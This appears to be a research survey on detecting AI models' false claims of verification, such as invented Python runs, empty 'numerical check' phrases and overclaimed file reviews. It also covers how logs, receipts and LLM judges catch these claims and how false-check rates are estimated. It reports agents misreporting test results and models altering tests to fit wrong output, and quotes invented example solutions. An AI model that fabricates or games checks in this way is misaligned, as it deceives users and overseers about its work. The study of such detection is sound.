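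Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal states of nine models to estimate when each had settled on its answer. The models often kept writing what looked like deliberation after that point. In 314 cases the researchers examined more closely, the answer never changed during these later steps. Replacing the text of such steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

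A step that changes nothing may still be a real check, however, because checking a correct answer usually leaves it as it was. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorts rechecks by what they achieve, and it puts one that rightly confirms a result in the same class as one that misses an error. Li and colleagues likewise say that their label "confabulated" describes when these steps occur and does not rule out a useful role. Researchers have to plant an error that a real check would catch in order to expose an empty one, so the self-check that the model ignored is stronger evidence than the percentages.

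Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by changing the conditions under which the model answers. If the model is mistaken about its tools, clearly stating that it has no interpreter should stop most of the false claims. Yin and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt reduced invented tool use only slightly, which suggests that this mistake is not the whole explanation. If the model is deceptive, it should make fewer false claims when told that someone will compare them with an execution log. If the claim is a stock phrase, neither change should have much effect, but asking for a different style of answer should.

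Even these results could be ambiguous, because a warning about logs might just prompt the model to write more carefully. Researchers could get better evidence by recording the model's internal states in many cases where they know whether code ran, and looking for a signal that distinguishes runs from non-runs. If that signal indicated "no run" just as the model wrote "I ran this", the model would not be mistaken about whether the code ran. Researchers could then alter the signal and see whether the model still makes the claim. It would still do so if the claim were a stock phrase, but a deceptive claim should depend on the signal.

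## Wording that signals an empty check

Most readers of a solution see only its text, but the wording of a claimed check can suggest that the model did little or no checking. Readers can use a suspicious phrase to decide where to ask for values, code or an argument, but it doesn't prove that the model skipped the check.

### Phrases to look for

| Cue | Example | What would back it up |
|---|---|---|
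| A verb of checking with no values | "A numerical check confirms the minimum." | The points tried and the value at each |
| A method named but not applied | "Solving the optimisation problem confirms this." | The equations and their solutions |
| A claim to have run code | "I ran this locally." | The code and a record of its output |
| Incidental detail | "Python 3.12 finished in 0.8 seconds." | The same record |
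| A precise decimal with no procedure | "The constant is 2.7740816." | The calculation and a bound on its error |
| Tests that "strongly support" a general claim | "Ten random cases strongly support the bound, so it holds." | A proof, or a conclusion limited to the ten cases |
| A bare statement of convergence | "The partial sums stabilise." | A bound on the terms left out |

Sheng and colleagues tell IneqMath's logical gap judge to fault both checks without values and methods without working. A named method is often the right one, which makes the omission easy to miss. In the triangle problem, for example, a model might write that "Lagrange multipliers confirm the minimum". Because the sides must add up to 3, this method looks for points where the expression changes at the same rate in a, b and c. The rates for a and b are 2a + 4bc/3 and 2b + 4ac/3, and setting them equal gives

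(a − b)(2 − 4c/3) = 0.

Since c is less than 3/2, a must equal b, and the same reasoning gives b = c. The minimum must therefore occur either at the equilateral triangle or at the edge of the domain, among the flat triangles. The expression equals 13/3 for the equilateral triangle and 4.5 for every flat triangle, so the minimum is 13/3. Without these steps, a claim that the method confirms the answer is unsupported.

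The best evidence for the cues about running code comes from Transluce's conversations with o3. The model sometimes claimed to have used an external laptop, once specifying a 2021 MacBook Pro. A mention of the model's own laptop is about as reliable as a cue can be, but "I ran this locally" is more ambiguous, because a coding agent can run commands on the user's computer.

A language model can produce details such as a software version or a running time as easily as any other text, so they are weaker evidence of a real check than they would be from a person, who would find them hard to invent consistently. Qwen2.5-Math's invented output reproduced Python's rounding in the last digit of a square root.

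A report can also sound thorough without naming any tool. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes an agent's report saying, "All tests passing. Workspace state verified and stable." The agent had left the faulty function unchanged. The tests it could see covered only whether the program loaded and how it handled empty input. The function failed a hidden test on other input. "All tests passing" may have been true of the visible tests, but "verified" suggested a much broader check.

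Automatic checking can also leave precise decimals untested. IneqMath's computation judge recomputes equations but skips any that the solution marks as approximate, so it would not test "≈ 2.7740816". The approximation judge might flag later arithmetic that uses the number, but it doesn't recompute the number itself.

A confident tone does not show that a model has checked its answer. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined language models' explanations for their labels of classroom talk. Hedges such as "might" and phrases such as "I think" and "I realize" were more common in explanations of wrong labels, while explanations of correct labels tended to be more assertive. Someone who applied that pattern to mathematical solutions would trust "verified" and "confirms", the same words models use when they claim checks they have not done.

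### A phrase search followed by a judge

Searching for phrases is fast, but it can't distinguish a harmless "clearly" from one that hides the main difficulty of a proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee therefore combined a search with an LLM judge to look for unsupported premises, which are claims that a proof relies on without proving them or citing a source.

The program first splits a proof into sentences and picks out every sentence with a phrase such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "well-known", "clearly" or "follows immediately". It then sends each one, with 300 characters of surrounding text, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that acts as a judge. The judge confirms a sentence only if it makes a non-trivial claim, the argument depends on that claim, and the visible text contains neither a proof nor a citation. The search is deliberately broad, and the judge is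 meant to remove the false alarms.

Researchers could look for empty checks instead by searching for "numerical check", "verified", "I ran", "output" and "converges". The judge would then decide whether the solution shows a computation that supports the claim. It would need more context than 300 characters, or about fifty words, because the values might be in a table half a page earlier. This version of the method still needs testing.

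Whether an asserted check gets caught would depend largely on the judge. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested language models as judges of olympiad-level proofs. They found that a judge sometimes invents the missing justification and then passes the proof. This mistake would be especially easy to make when a solution only asserts a check. A judge that worked out the derivative on o4-mini's slice would find that the claim was true, and might overlook that the solution never showed the work.

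One of their prompts uses this habit by telling the judge to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair. Others tell the judge not to accept "it is easy to see" or "one can verify" in place of a justification. But with prompts designed to find errors, the open model GPT-OSS-120B rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, depending on the prompt. Even the most sceptical prompt correctly identified only 108 of the 140 errors in a development set, though twelve different prompts together found 137.

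Naik and colleagues got a better balance between the two kinds of error by combining verdicts. They ran eight prompts, one of them five times, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts were favourable. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B rejected about 14% of correct proofs and accepted about 14% of flawed ones. Those error rates are for whole proofs, so a judge of single sentences about checking might do better or worse.

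The model that IneqMath uses as its logical gap judge, o4-mini, may be more likely to miss empty checks than errors in concrete mathematics. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges of written reasoning, altered steps in chains of thought and tested whether judges noticed. The altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted tended to contain procedural words such as "let", "substitute" and "just need". Fractions, roots and other concrete mathematics were more common in the steps it caught. Empty checks usually consist of procedural wording with no mathematics.

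### The audit of eight proofs

In a June 2026 paper, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried their method on eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from the first batch of First Proof. They report that one person read the proofs before running the program and found at least one unsupported premise in each.

The phrase search flagged six sentences. The judge confirmed five, all of which were real faults according to the human reading. But these five came from only four of the proofs, so the method missed the other four proofs.

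The sixth sentence used "well-known" for an elementary fact, which the judge should have let pass. The judge crashed before giving a verdict, so it never rejected anything in the audit. The results therefore don't show whether the second stage can remove false alarms. They also don't show how the method handles sound proofs, because there were none.

The sample is also tiny. A judge whose confirmations are right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The share of flawed proofs that the method catches could plausibly be from 16% to 84%. The paper combines its 100% precision and 50% recall into an F1 score of about 0.67, even though it calculates precision over sentences and recall over proofs.

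None of the four missed proofs used a phrase on the list to introduce its faulty premise. One used a formula for shifted powers as if it were ordinary algebra, in a setting where the formula needs corrections. Another applied a real theorem to a case it doesn't cover, and two applied classical results in a new setting without showing that they still held. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest also searching for each named theorem and comparing its conditions with the problem. They believe this would have caught three of the four.

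A judge that can spot unsupported premises may still fail to spot false claims of checking. It might be able to assess "This is a standard argument" from general knowledge, because that is a statement about mathematics. But "I checked this numerically" is a statement about what the model did, so mathematical knowledge cannot establish whether it is true.

### Rechecking and talk of rechecking

*Self-Verification Dilemma* offers a strict rule that annotators can use to identify checks in chains of thought. A sentence begins a recheck only if the model has already stated some result, the sentence's purpose is to find out whether that result is correct, and the sentence carries out or starts an action that could settle the matter, such as recomputing a value, substituting an answer back into an equation or looking for a counterexample.

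The rule excludes conclusions, plans, first-time calculations and general remarks such as "Let me think again." The annotation instructions list typical words, including "verify", "recompute" and "plug in", but what happened to the result matters more than the wording. A recheck counts as corrective only if the earlier result was wrong, the recheck exposes the error, and a correct result replaces it. A recheck that reaches the same answer is confirmatory, even if its wording is emphatic.

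Annotators labeling claimed checks in a finished solution would also need to require that the text show the check being done. One of the study's examples of a confirmatory recheck is "Double-checking confirms the previous conclusion." This sentence could count as a recheck in the study, which examined whether rechecks changed anything. In a finished solution, it would be an asserted check because it doesn't show any checking.

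The researchers used GPT-5 to apply these rules to reasoning by four open models on competition problems. Steps in which a model commented on or questioned its own reasoning often made up a third or more of all steps. These steps were most frequent on MATH-500, the easiest of the tests, so frequent checking language does not show that a problem needed careful checking. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of these steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks changed nothing.

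A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of the steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7%. The expert found that 54 of 482 rechecks, or about 11%, corrected an error.

That small share still affects accuracy. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise sentences that begin a recheck, then interrupted the model each time with a statement that no further checking was needed. This shortened the reasoning of three models by 11% to 13% on average but lowered their average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers interrupted only rechecks that resembled earlier, mostly unnecessary ones, two of the models became slightly more accurate and the third model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

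The classifier was right about 97% of the time, so it is easy to recognise from the wording when a model announces a recheck. But the wording doesn't show whether the model uses the recheck. Zhao and colleagues got a model to use a self-check it had been ignoring by altering its internal states while leaving the text unchanged. Most of the steps they classed as decorative were ordinary intermediate calculations, so a search for checking language would have missed them.

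### An annotated solution

Suppose a model without an interpreter has to find the minimum of x² + 16/x for positive x. The six sentences below are an invented solution, with notes on how an annotator might treat each one.

| Sentence | Annotation |
|---|---|
| "At x = 1, 2 and 4, the expression equals 17, 12 and 20." | Correct values, used only to explore the problem. No fault. |
| "Setting the derivative 2x − 16/x² to zero gives x = 2." | A first calculation with its working, so not a recheck. No fault. |
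| "The second-derivative test confirms that this is the global minimum." | A method named but not applied. At a single point, the test could show only a local minimum. |
| "I also ran a grid search in Python 3.12, which took 0.8 seconds and returned 12.000000." | A fabricated execution, with incidental detail and a precise decimal. |
| "Substituting x = 2 back in gives 4 + 8 = 12, as before." | A real recheck that confirms the earlier value. |
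| "A final check confirms that no other x gives less, so the minimum is 12." | An asserted check in place of the main argument. |

The answer is correct, and one line would have proved it:

x² + 16/x − 12 = (x − 2)²(x + 4)/x,

which is never negative when x is positive. With this line, the solution would need neither the second-derivative test nor the final check.

Under the rule from Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, a judge looks only for claims that the argument depends on. Such a judge would not flag the sentence about Python, because nothing in the argument depends on the grid search once the solution contains the factorisation. The sentence would still be false, so the requirement that the argument depend on the claim is suitable for measuring unsupported arguments but not for counting false reports.

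The phrase list alone is a poor guide. The only sentence that rechecks an earlier result does so by substitution and uses none of the usual verbs of checking.

### Where wording misleads

Wording that can signal an empty check also appears in honest solutions. Mathematicians write "one can verify" when the verification is routine, and a model that has run code in an interpreter should say so. Counting these phrases therefore does not show how many checks were false, and a model that carefully reports its real checks could use them more often than one that rarely checks anything.

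A report can also mislead by omission, which leaves no claim for a search to find. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, including a collection of mathematical proofs. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the unread files in another 213, so about a third of the misleading reports contained no explicit false claim of complete coverage.

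Counting only explicit claims can reverse a comparison between models. When xAI's Grok-4.6 left a review incomplete, it falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of cases, compared with 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Grok usually said nothing about the missing files, whereas Opus 5 either made a false claim or admitted the gap. When Smyth and colleagues counted silence as misleading too, the rates were about 76% for Grok and 59% for Opus 5. These agents were reading files rather than doing calculations, but a mathematical solution can have the same kind of omission, such as giving the minimum as 13/3 without disclosing that most triangles remain unexamined.

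Training a model to avoid the listed phrases might make the problem harder to see. If training penalised "a numerical check confirms that the minimum is 13/3", the model could learn to write "the minimum is 13/3", which has no more support. If training rewarded checks that come with values, the model could learn to invent the values. In either case, results from the phrase search would improve, but the mathematics would not. Developers could guard against this by keeping some phrases out of training and by using a measure that doesn't depend on wording, such as a comparison with execution logs.

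## Testing a claim against evidence, and measuring how often it is false

A tester's access determines what they can establish about a claimed check. A tester with the execution log can look for a record of the check. One with only the finished solution can redo the calculation, and one who can still query the model can question it or see whether it catches a planted error.

### With an execution log

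Suppose a model says of the formula n² + n + 41, "I ran this in Python for n up to 1,000 and every value was prime." A tester would check the log for a call to Python, an input that covers n up to 1,000, and a result with no composite numbers. If a complete log has no such call, the model fabricated the execution. If the call stopped at n = 39, the model ran the code but overstated the range. If correct code covered the whole range, the output must have shown that 1,681, the value at n = 40, is not prime, and the model misreported the result.

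*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a step as verification only if the agent obtains outside evidence about a candidate solution it already has. Running a test on the candidate counts, but exploring the task beforehand or writing "looks correct" does not. Under this rule, a model that used Python to find an answer and then wrote "verified in Python" would need a second run to back up its claim.

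A log is most useful when the model can't alter it. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), separate software records every command, and a script compares the record with the agent's account. A reported step with no matching command may be fabricated, and a command the agent left out of its account is a hidden action. The script also compares details, so it would catch an agent that sent its request to Ashburn but reported searching the Montreal region.

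*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds protection against forgery. The software that runs the tools issues a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, digital fingerprints of the input and output, and a signature made with a key that the model doesn't have. Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic agent responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 87.6% of misreported counts. Mathematical solutions would be harder to check. Each planted reference cited a nonexistent call number, but "I ran this in Python" cites no number, so a program would first have to work out which call the sentence refers to.

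In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a verifier to have access to the log. They built a verifier called Sauron, which searches the log and the files an agent leaves behind, and relies on a statement only after a separate step has compared it with its source. They tested it on 637 pairs of sessions with a simulated personal assistant. One session in each pair had a planted fault, such as a fabricated claim, and the other was clean. They also tested Autorubric, an LLM judge, with and without the log. All the verifiers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

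| Verifier | What it could read | Faulty sessions flagged | Clean sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Log and final files | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric | Final answer and full log | 84% | 13% |
| Autorubric | Final answer only | 51% | 68% |

When the judge saw only the final answer, it flagged clean sessions more often than faulty ones. The sessions all came from one agent and none involved mathematics, so the percentages may not carry over. But a judge that reads only a mathematical solution is limited in the same way.

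Agents often ignore evidence of an error that is already in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

A claim can also match the log but still mislead if the tool's output is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that LLM verifiers reversed their judgments in most cases when the tool's response included a relevant disclosure instead of omitting it. In mathematics, the claim "the partial sums stopped changing" would match a log of the harmonic series summed in single precision, although the series diverges.

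A missing log entry disproves some claims but not others. If the log is complete and has no call to Python, "I ran this in Python" is false. "I checked this numerically" could still be true, because the model may have done the arithmetic in its chain of thought. Sanayei and colleagues build a similar limit into Sauron, which treats a missing tool call as proof only that the call is missing. To test the claim of a numerical check, the tester also needs the chain of thought, and if the company hides it, the claim remains undetermined. Even a full chain of thought can't rule out that the model did a small sum, since models can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

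### With only the text

Without a log, a tester can recompute the numbers in the solution, as IneqMath's computation judge does, but rounded numbers need some care. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, tested the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. In their system, Wolfram Language and the proof assistant Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value at the only critical point but could not prove that it was the maximum, so its result was inconclusive.

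If a number in the solution is wrong, like the number o3 incorrectly called prime, the check did not succeed as described. But a wrong number doesn't show that the model invented the check, since it may have attempted the calculation and made a mistake.

A right number doesn't show that the model did the check either. Qwen2.5-Math reproduced Python's digits for a square root without running Python. A right number is weaker evidence the more easily the model could have produced it some other way. Suppose that half of a model's claimed checks are real, and that the number is right in 99% of the real ones and 60% of the invented ones. A right number then raises the probability that the check was real only from 50% to about 62%. An invented nine-digit remainder would almost never be right, so unless the model had memorised the answer, a correct one is strong evidence that it did some calculation,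 though not that it used Python.

The tester can run any code included in the solution. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that runs the code for papers by AI agents and saves the logs and outputs as evidence for or against each claim. Eigner and colleagues also translate code literally into a sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", which makes an insufficient check easier to spot.

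The framework also includes perturbation tests, which change one assumption or constant at a time and repeat the check. If the check still passes when the change should matter, it never used that assumption or constant. Such a test would have exposed the IneqMath script that left out the 2/3 in the equation it was meant to verify, because the script would have given the same result with 5 in place of 2/3.

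### With access to the model

A tester who can still query the model can ask for the inputs and intermediate values of a claimed check. Correct values are weak evidence that the check happened, because the model may have calculated them only when asked. It is better to ask for details the model can't reconstruct. For example, if a model claims to have tested an inequality on ten random triangles, the tester can make several copies of the conversation and ask in each one which triangles the model used. If the lists differ, at most one can show the triangles it actually tested.

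Agreement between the copies would be weaker evidence, since a model may tend to pick the same "random" numbers. Different lists don't prove that the original check never happened, because the software may have discarded the chain of thought that listed the triangles.

A planted error can show whether a model checks work when asked to. The error should look plausible but be easy to find by recalculating. In a table of values of n² + n + 41, for example, the entry for n = 31 is 1,033. A tester could change it to 1,013, which is also prime, so the table would still look right. Anyone who adds 961, 31 and 41 will find the mistake. If the model replies, "I recomputed every entry and they are all correct," its report is probably false.

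This test needs two controls. The tester should also give the model the unaltered table, because a model that always reports an error would otherwise pass. The tester should also ask separately for the value at n = 31. If the model nearly always gets that value right but misses the altered entry, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, has models try to prove theorems that have been altered to make them false. According to *Theorist Toolbox*, the strongest model tested produced "proofs" of such statements about 29% of the time. Tests like these measure how a model behaves on the tester's task, so they can't establish whether a particular claim in an earlier solution was true.

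### A checker for papers by AI agents

The most fully tested method for matching claims to evidence comes from outside mathematics. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces the numbers in papers written by AI agents to the files those agents produced. The papers come from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in the sciences.

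The program extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and the words around it. It then searches the agent's result files for values that round to the same number at the stated precision. It ignores the agent's prose, notes and code, because a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

One number can appear in many places, so the program also scores how many words the claim shares with the label of each matching entry. In one paper, an agent reported that "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749. A result file had the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the two matched well. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting.

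The program then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could be a coincidence. The program gives one of three verdicts:

- Certified: the number matches an entry whose label fits the claim, and it scores higher than every decoy.
- Unattributed: the number appears in the files, but the program can't identify the right source.
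- Untraced: the number doesn't appear in any usable result entry at the stated precision.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human labels on 211 claims, of which 158 were traceable to the right source and 53 were not. They also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same excerpts and candidate sources that the human annotators saw.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted | Other claims accepted |
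|---|---|---|
| Accept any number that appears in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

Searching for the number alone was almost useless, because 47 of the 53 unsupported claims used real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The annotators found no source for the other six, but an agent may have calculated a value without saving it, so even these were not necessarily fabricated.

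Of the 85 claims the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But in papers that were not used during its development, it found only about a third of the traceable claims, after the researchers adjusted for the extra certified claims they had deliberately included in the sample. Most of the claims it did not certify in those papers were also traceable, so "unattributed" and "untraced" do not mean false.

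### Adapting the checker to mathematics

The checker would overlook many false reports of checking in mathematics. It starts from a number in the text, so it would miss "a numerical check confirms the minimum". It also skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years in research papers but are often the result in mathematics, as with 1,681. It also can't recognise that 13/3 and 26/6 are equal.

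A version for mathematics would have to start with the action the model claims to have taken. For each claim, it would record the method, the inputs and the stated result, then look for them in the log and the chain of thought. Matching words would help less, because mathematical code tends to use names like x and n. Instead, it could evaluate the claimed formula and the logged code at several points and compare the results.

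The decoys would also need to change the inputs. Suppose a solution claims to have calculated F(1) = 13/3. A suitable decoy would be the false claim that F(0.9) = 13/3. If the program accepts both, it has matched only the number, not the calculation.

Finally, the program would need to judge separately what the computation supports. Eigner and colleagues distinguish a general proof, an exact certificate, a check on examples and numerical evidence. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, separates exploratory calculations, which carry "no logical load", from those on which a result depends. If a model ran a check that covered too few cases, the program would mark its report of the run as true but also record that the run did not establish the answer.

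Checking a claim with several mathematical programs still leaves the risk of misreading it. In Eigner and colleagues' system, one AI model writes the code for Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. If the model misreads the claim, it may make the same mistake in all three, and the programs will then give matching answers to the wrong question.

### LLM judges of proofs

Each of these methods requires finding the claims in a solution and deciding what they mean. At scale, an LLM judge usually does this, sometimes after a phrase search as a first filter. Two studies from 2026 show that such judges can be unreliable on proofs.

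*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares grades from 48 experts with those from seven LLM judges on proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Among the judges, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Both models have since been superseded, so current judges may do better.

A judge's pass rate can be close to the experts' even when the judge gets many individual proofs wrong. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven judges. But DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in its pass rate.

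The errors also varied by subject. Judges tended to grade too high in combinatorics and too low in complex analysis, where they penalized proofs for leaving out routine steps, which the experts allowed. For Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, grades rose slightly with the amount of mathematical formatting in a proof. A false check that includes formulas might therefore improve a solution's grade.

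Naik and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. It ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less likely to give the same verdict when asked about a proof three times. Besides inventing missing arguments, judges sometimes repeated a proof's error and approved the proof.

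The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether better instructions help. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter grading standard, and its agreement with the experts barely changed. Naik and colleagues found that a prompt that required step-by-step grading led GPT-5.2 to reject many sound proofs, which made it much less accurate. Changing how a judge reads a proof may matter more than changing the standard, but the studies also used different problems.

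Asking a judge to document its checks doesn't establish that it made them. Jenne and colleagues told their reviewing models to list the steps they had independently checked and to distinguish facts they had verified from facts merely stated in the proof. This makes a review easier to follow, but the listed checks are still claims that need to be tested against evidence.

### The false-check rate

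The false-check rate is the share of claimed checks that have no matching computation. An insufficient check doesn't count, because the computation took place.

The rate of false claims depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose 100 solutions contain 250 claimed checks, of which 50 are false. Then 20% of the claims are false. If the false claims appear in 30 solutions, and only 60 solutions claim any check, then 30% of all solutions contain a false claim, as do 50% of the solutions that claim a check. If the solutions' conclusions depend on 80 of the claims, and 32 of these are false, the rate among those claims is 40%.

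| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Solutions that claim a check | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| All claimed checks | 50 of 250 | 20% |
| Claims that carry the argument | 32 of 80 | 40% |

The rate per solution helps a reader decide whether to trust a whole solution. The rate per claim measures how truthfully the model reports its checks, and the last rate measures how often a false report replaces part of a proof. A model can lower its rate per solution by claiming fewer checks, without reporting them more truthfully.

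Studies of AI agents use still other denominators. Williams and colleagues count misbehaviour per 100,000 turns of conversation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts severe overselling per session and finds it in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from one collection but 0.1% of 3,627 from another. The measured rate can therefore depend as much on which conversations are studied as on the unit.

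Some claims will remain undetermined, usually because the chain of thought is hidden. If 50 of 100 claims have a matching computation, 20 are clearly false and 30 are undetermined, the false-check rate is between 20% and 50%. Leaving out the undetermined claims would give 20 of 70, or about 29%, but this assumes that false claims are as common among the undetermined claims as among the rest.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

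Suppose a detector flags 60 of 200 solutions as containing a false check. Its precision is 0.8, so 48 of the 60 flags are right. Its recall is 0.5, so those 48 are only half of the solutions with a false check. The estimated total is 96 solutions, or 48%. In general,

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall,

which here is 30% × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 48%. Precision and recall must use the same unit as the rate, in this case whole solutions.

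The estimate is sensitive to recall. It would be 80 solutions with a recall of 0.6 and 120 with a recall of 0.4. Recall is also the harder number to measure, because the missed cases are among the solutions that the detector did not flag, so people have to examine a random sample of those as well.

For example, if 60 of 200 solutions are flagged, graders might label all 60 and a random 50 of the other 140. If they find false claims of checking in 48 of the flagged solutions and 17 of the random sample, the estimated total is 48 + 140 × 17/50, or about 96. The 95% margin of error is about 15 solutions, so the rate for these 200 solutions is probably between 40% and 55%. The graders would need logs and chains of thought to label the solutions.

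Precision measured on one model may be badly wrong for another. The detector above wrongly flags 12 of the 104 solutions without a false check, or 11.5%. Suppose a better model has false checks in only 20 of 200 solutions. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector would flag 10 of those 20 and about 21 of the other 180. Using the old precision of 0.8 would give an estimate of about 49 solutions instead of 20. A safer formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, is

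true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate).

It gives the right answer for both models, provided that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

A checker's recall can also differ between sets of claims, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results show. In papers held back for testing, their checker certified about 23% of the claims, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.34. Multiplying the certified share by the precision and dividing by the recall implies that about 64% of the claims were traceable. For OpenAI's agent astra-6, the checker certified 76% of claims, and the same correction gives an impossible figure of more than 200%. The checker must therefore have found far more than a third of that agent's traceable claims.

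The researchers report nearly equal recall for sol-5.6 (another OpenAI agent) and the rest. But they had aimed to draw about 40% of the labelled claims from those the checker certified, which makes the recall figures more similar. Some of the difference between agents may therefore reflect how easily the checker could match their files.

Rates per claim need a further adjustment because claims in the same solution are not independent. Twenty invented checks in one solution are weaker evidence about a model than one invented check in each of twenty solutions. To allow for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of individual claims.

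Human labels also contain errors. Two annotators in that study agreed on 93.8% of 48 claims, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same. Every change was towards "wrong source", so the earlier labels had probably counted too many claims as traceable.

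## What makes reported checks more trustworthy

A model with a Python interpreter can run a check instead of inventing one. But a program that tests too little can still finish without an error. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this problem in finite element analysis, an engineering method that divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates.

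In one study, six models attempted each of 17 programming tasks five times in each of two agent programs. One program, SimpleAgent, accepted a submission only if the model had run some code and its latest run had ended without an error. Across both programs, the models submitted 926 solutions, and 249 of them failed an independent evaluation. Of those failures, 146 came from SimpleAgent, so at least that many wrong solutions followed a real run.

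### Real runs with weak tests

Hamdi and colleagues used LLM judges to classify the faults in the models' checks of the 249 failed solutions. One solution could have several faults.

| Fault in the checking | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its code only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks too general to confirm the numbers | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as the symmetry of a matrix |
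| Expected results with the same error as the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
| A test or its interpretation changed to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests had passed |
| Too large a permitted error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's test would have passed an answer of zero |

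The two most common faults often occur together, and 88% of the failures had at least one of them. A simpler problem shows how they combine. The area of an ellipse with half-axes a and b is πab. A program that returns πa² instead is right for every circle, and doubling both axes quadruples its result, as it should. A model that tried ten circles and the doubling rule could truthfully report that all its tests had passed. The case a = 2, b = 1 would expose the error, because the area is 2π and the program gives 4π. But even that test would pass if the model also used πa² to calculate the expected area.

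The percentages cover only failures, so they don't show how often models test correct programs just as narrowly. They are also approximate, because three judges chose identical sets of labels for only 104 of the 249 solutions, and another model decided the rest.

A model that writes good programs may still write poor tests. In a separate trial without an interpreter, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, at 87.1%, but on average only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests.

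Hamdi and colleagues also tried having one model write the code and another test it. The tester worked from the task description. It could run the coder's program but not read its source, and only the tester could approve a submission. In one case, the first program by Fable, the coder, agreed with a known exact solution to about ten decimal places. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes, and the program failed seven of Astra's 15 tests. Fable used Astra's feedback to correct two errors, and the final program passed 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

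With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 attempts succeeded, and with the roles reversed, 75 did. Without a tester or an interpreter, Astra succeeded 70 times and Fable 74. The researchers did not test either model alone with an interpreter, so some of the improvement may have come from running code at all. The 16 wrong programs that the pairs submitted also passed every test in the tester's final set.

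### Evidence attached to each claim

A stricter approach is to ignore a claimed check unless its evidence comes with it. *Theorist Toolbox*, by Moran Koren, applies this rule to economic theory written with language models. Any claim that other results depend on has to pass four gates:

1. The proof marks every gap and doesn't use phrases like "it is easy to see".
2. A second model tries to refute the claim, and a person decides which of its objections are sound.
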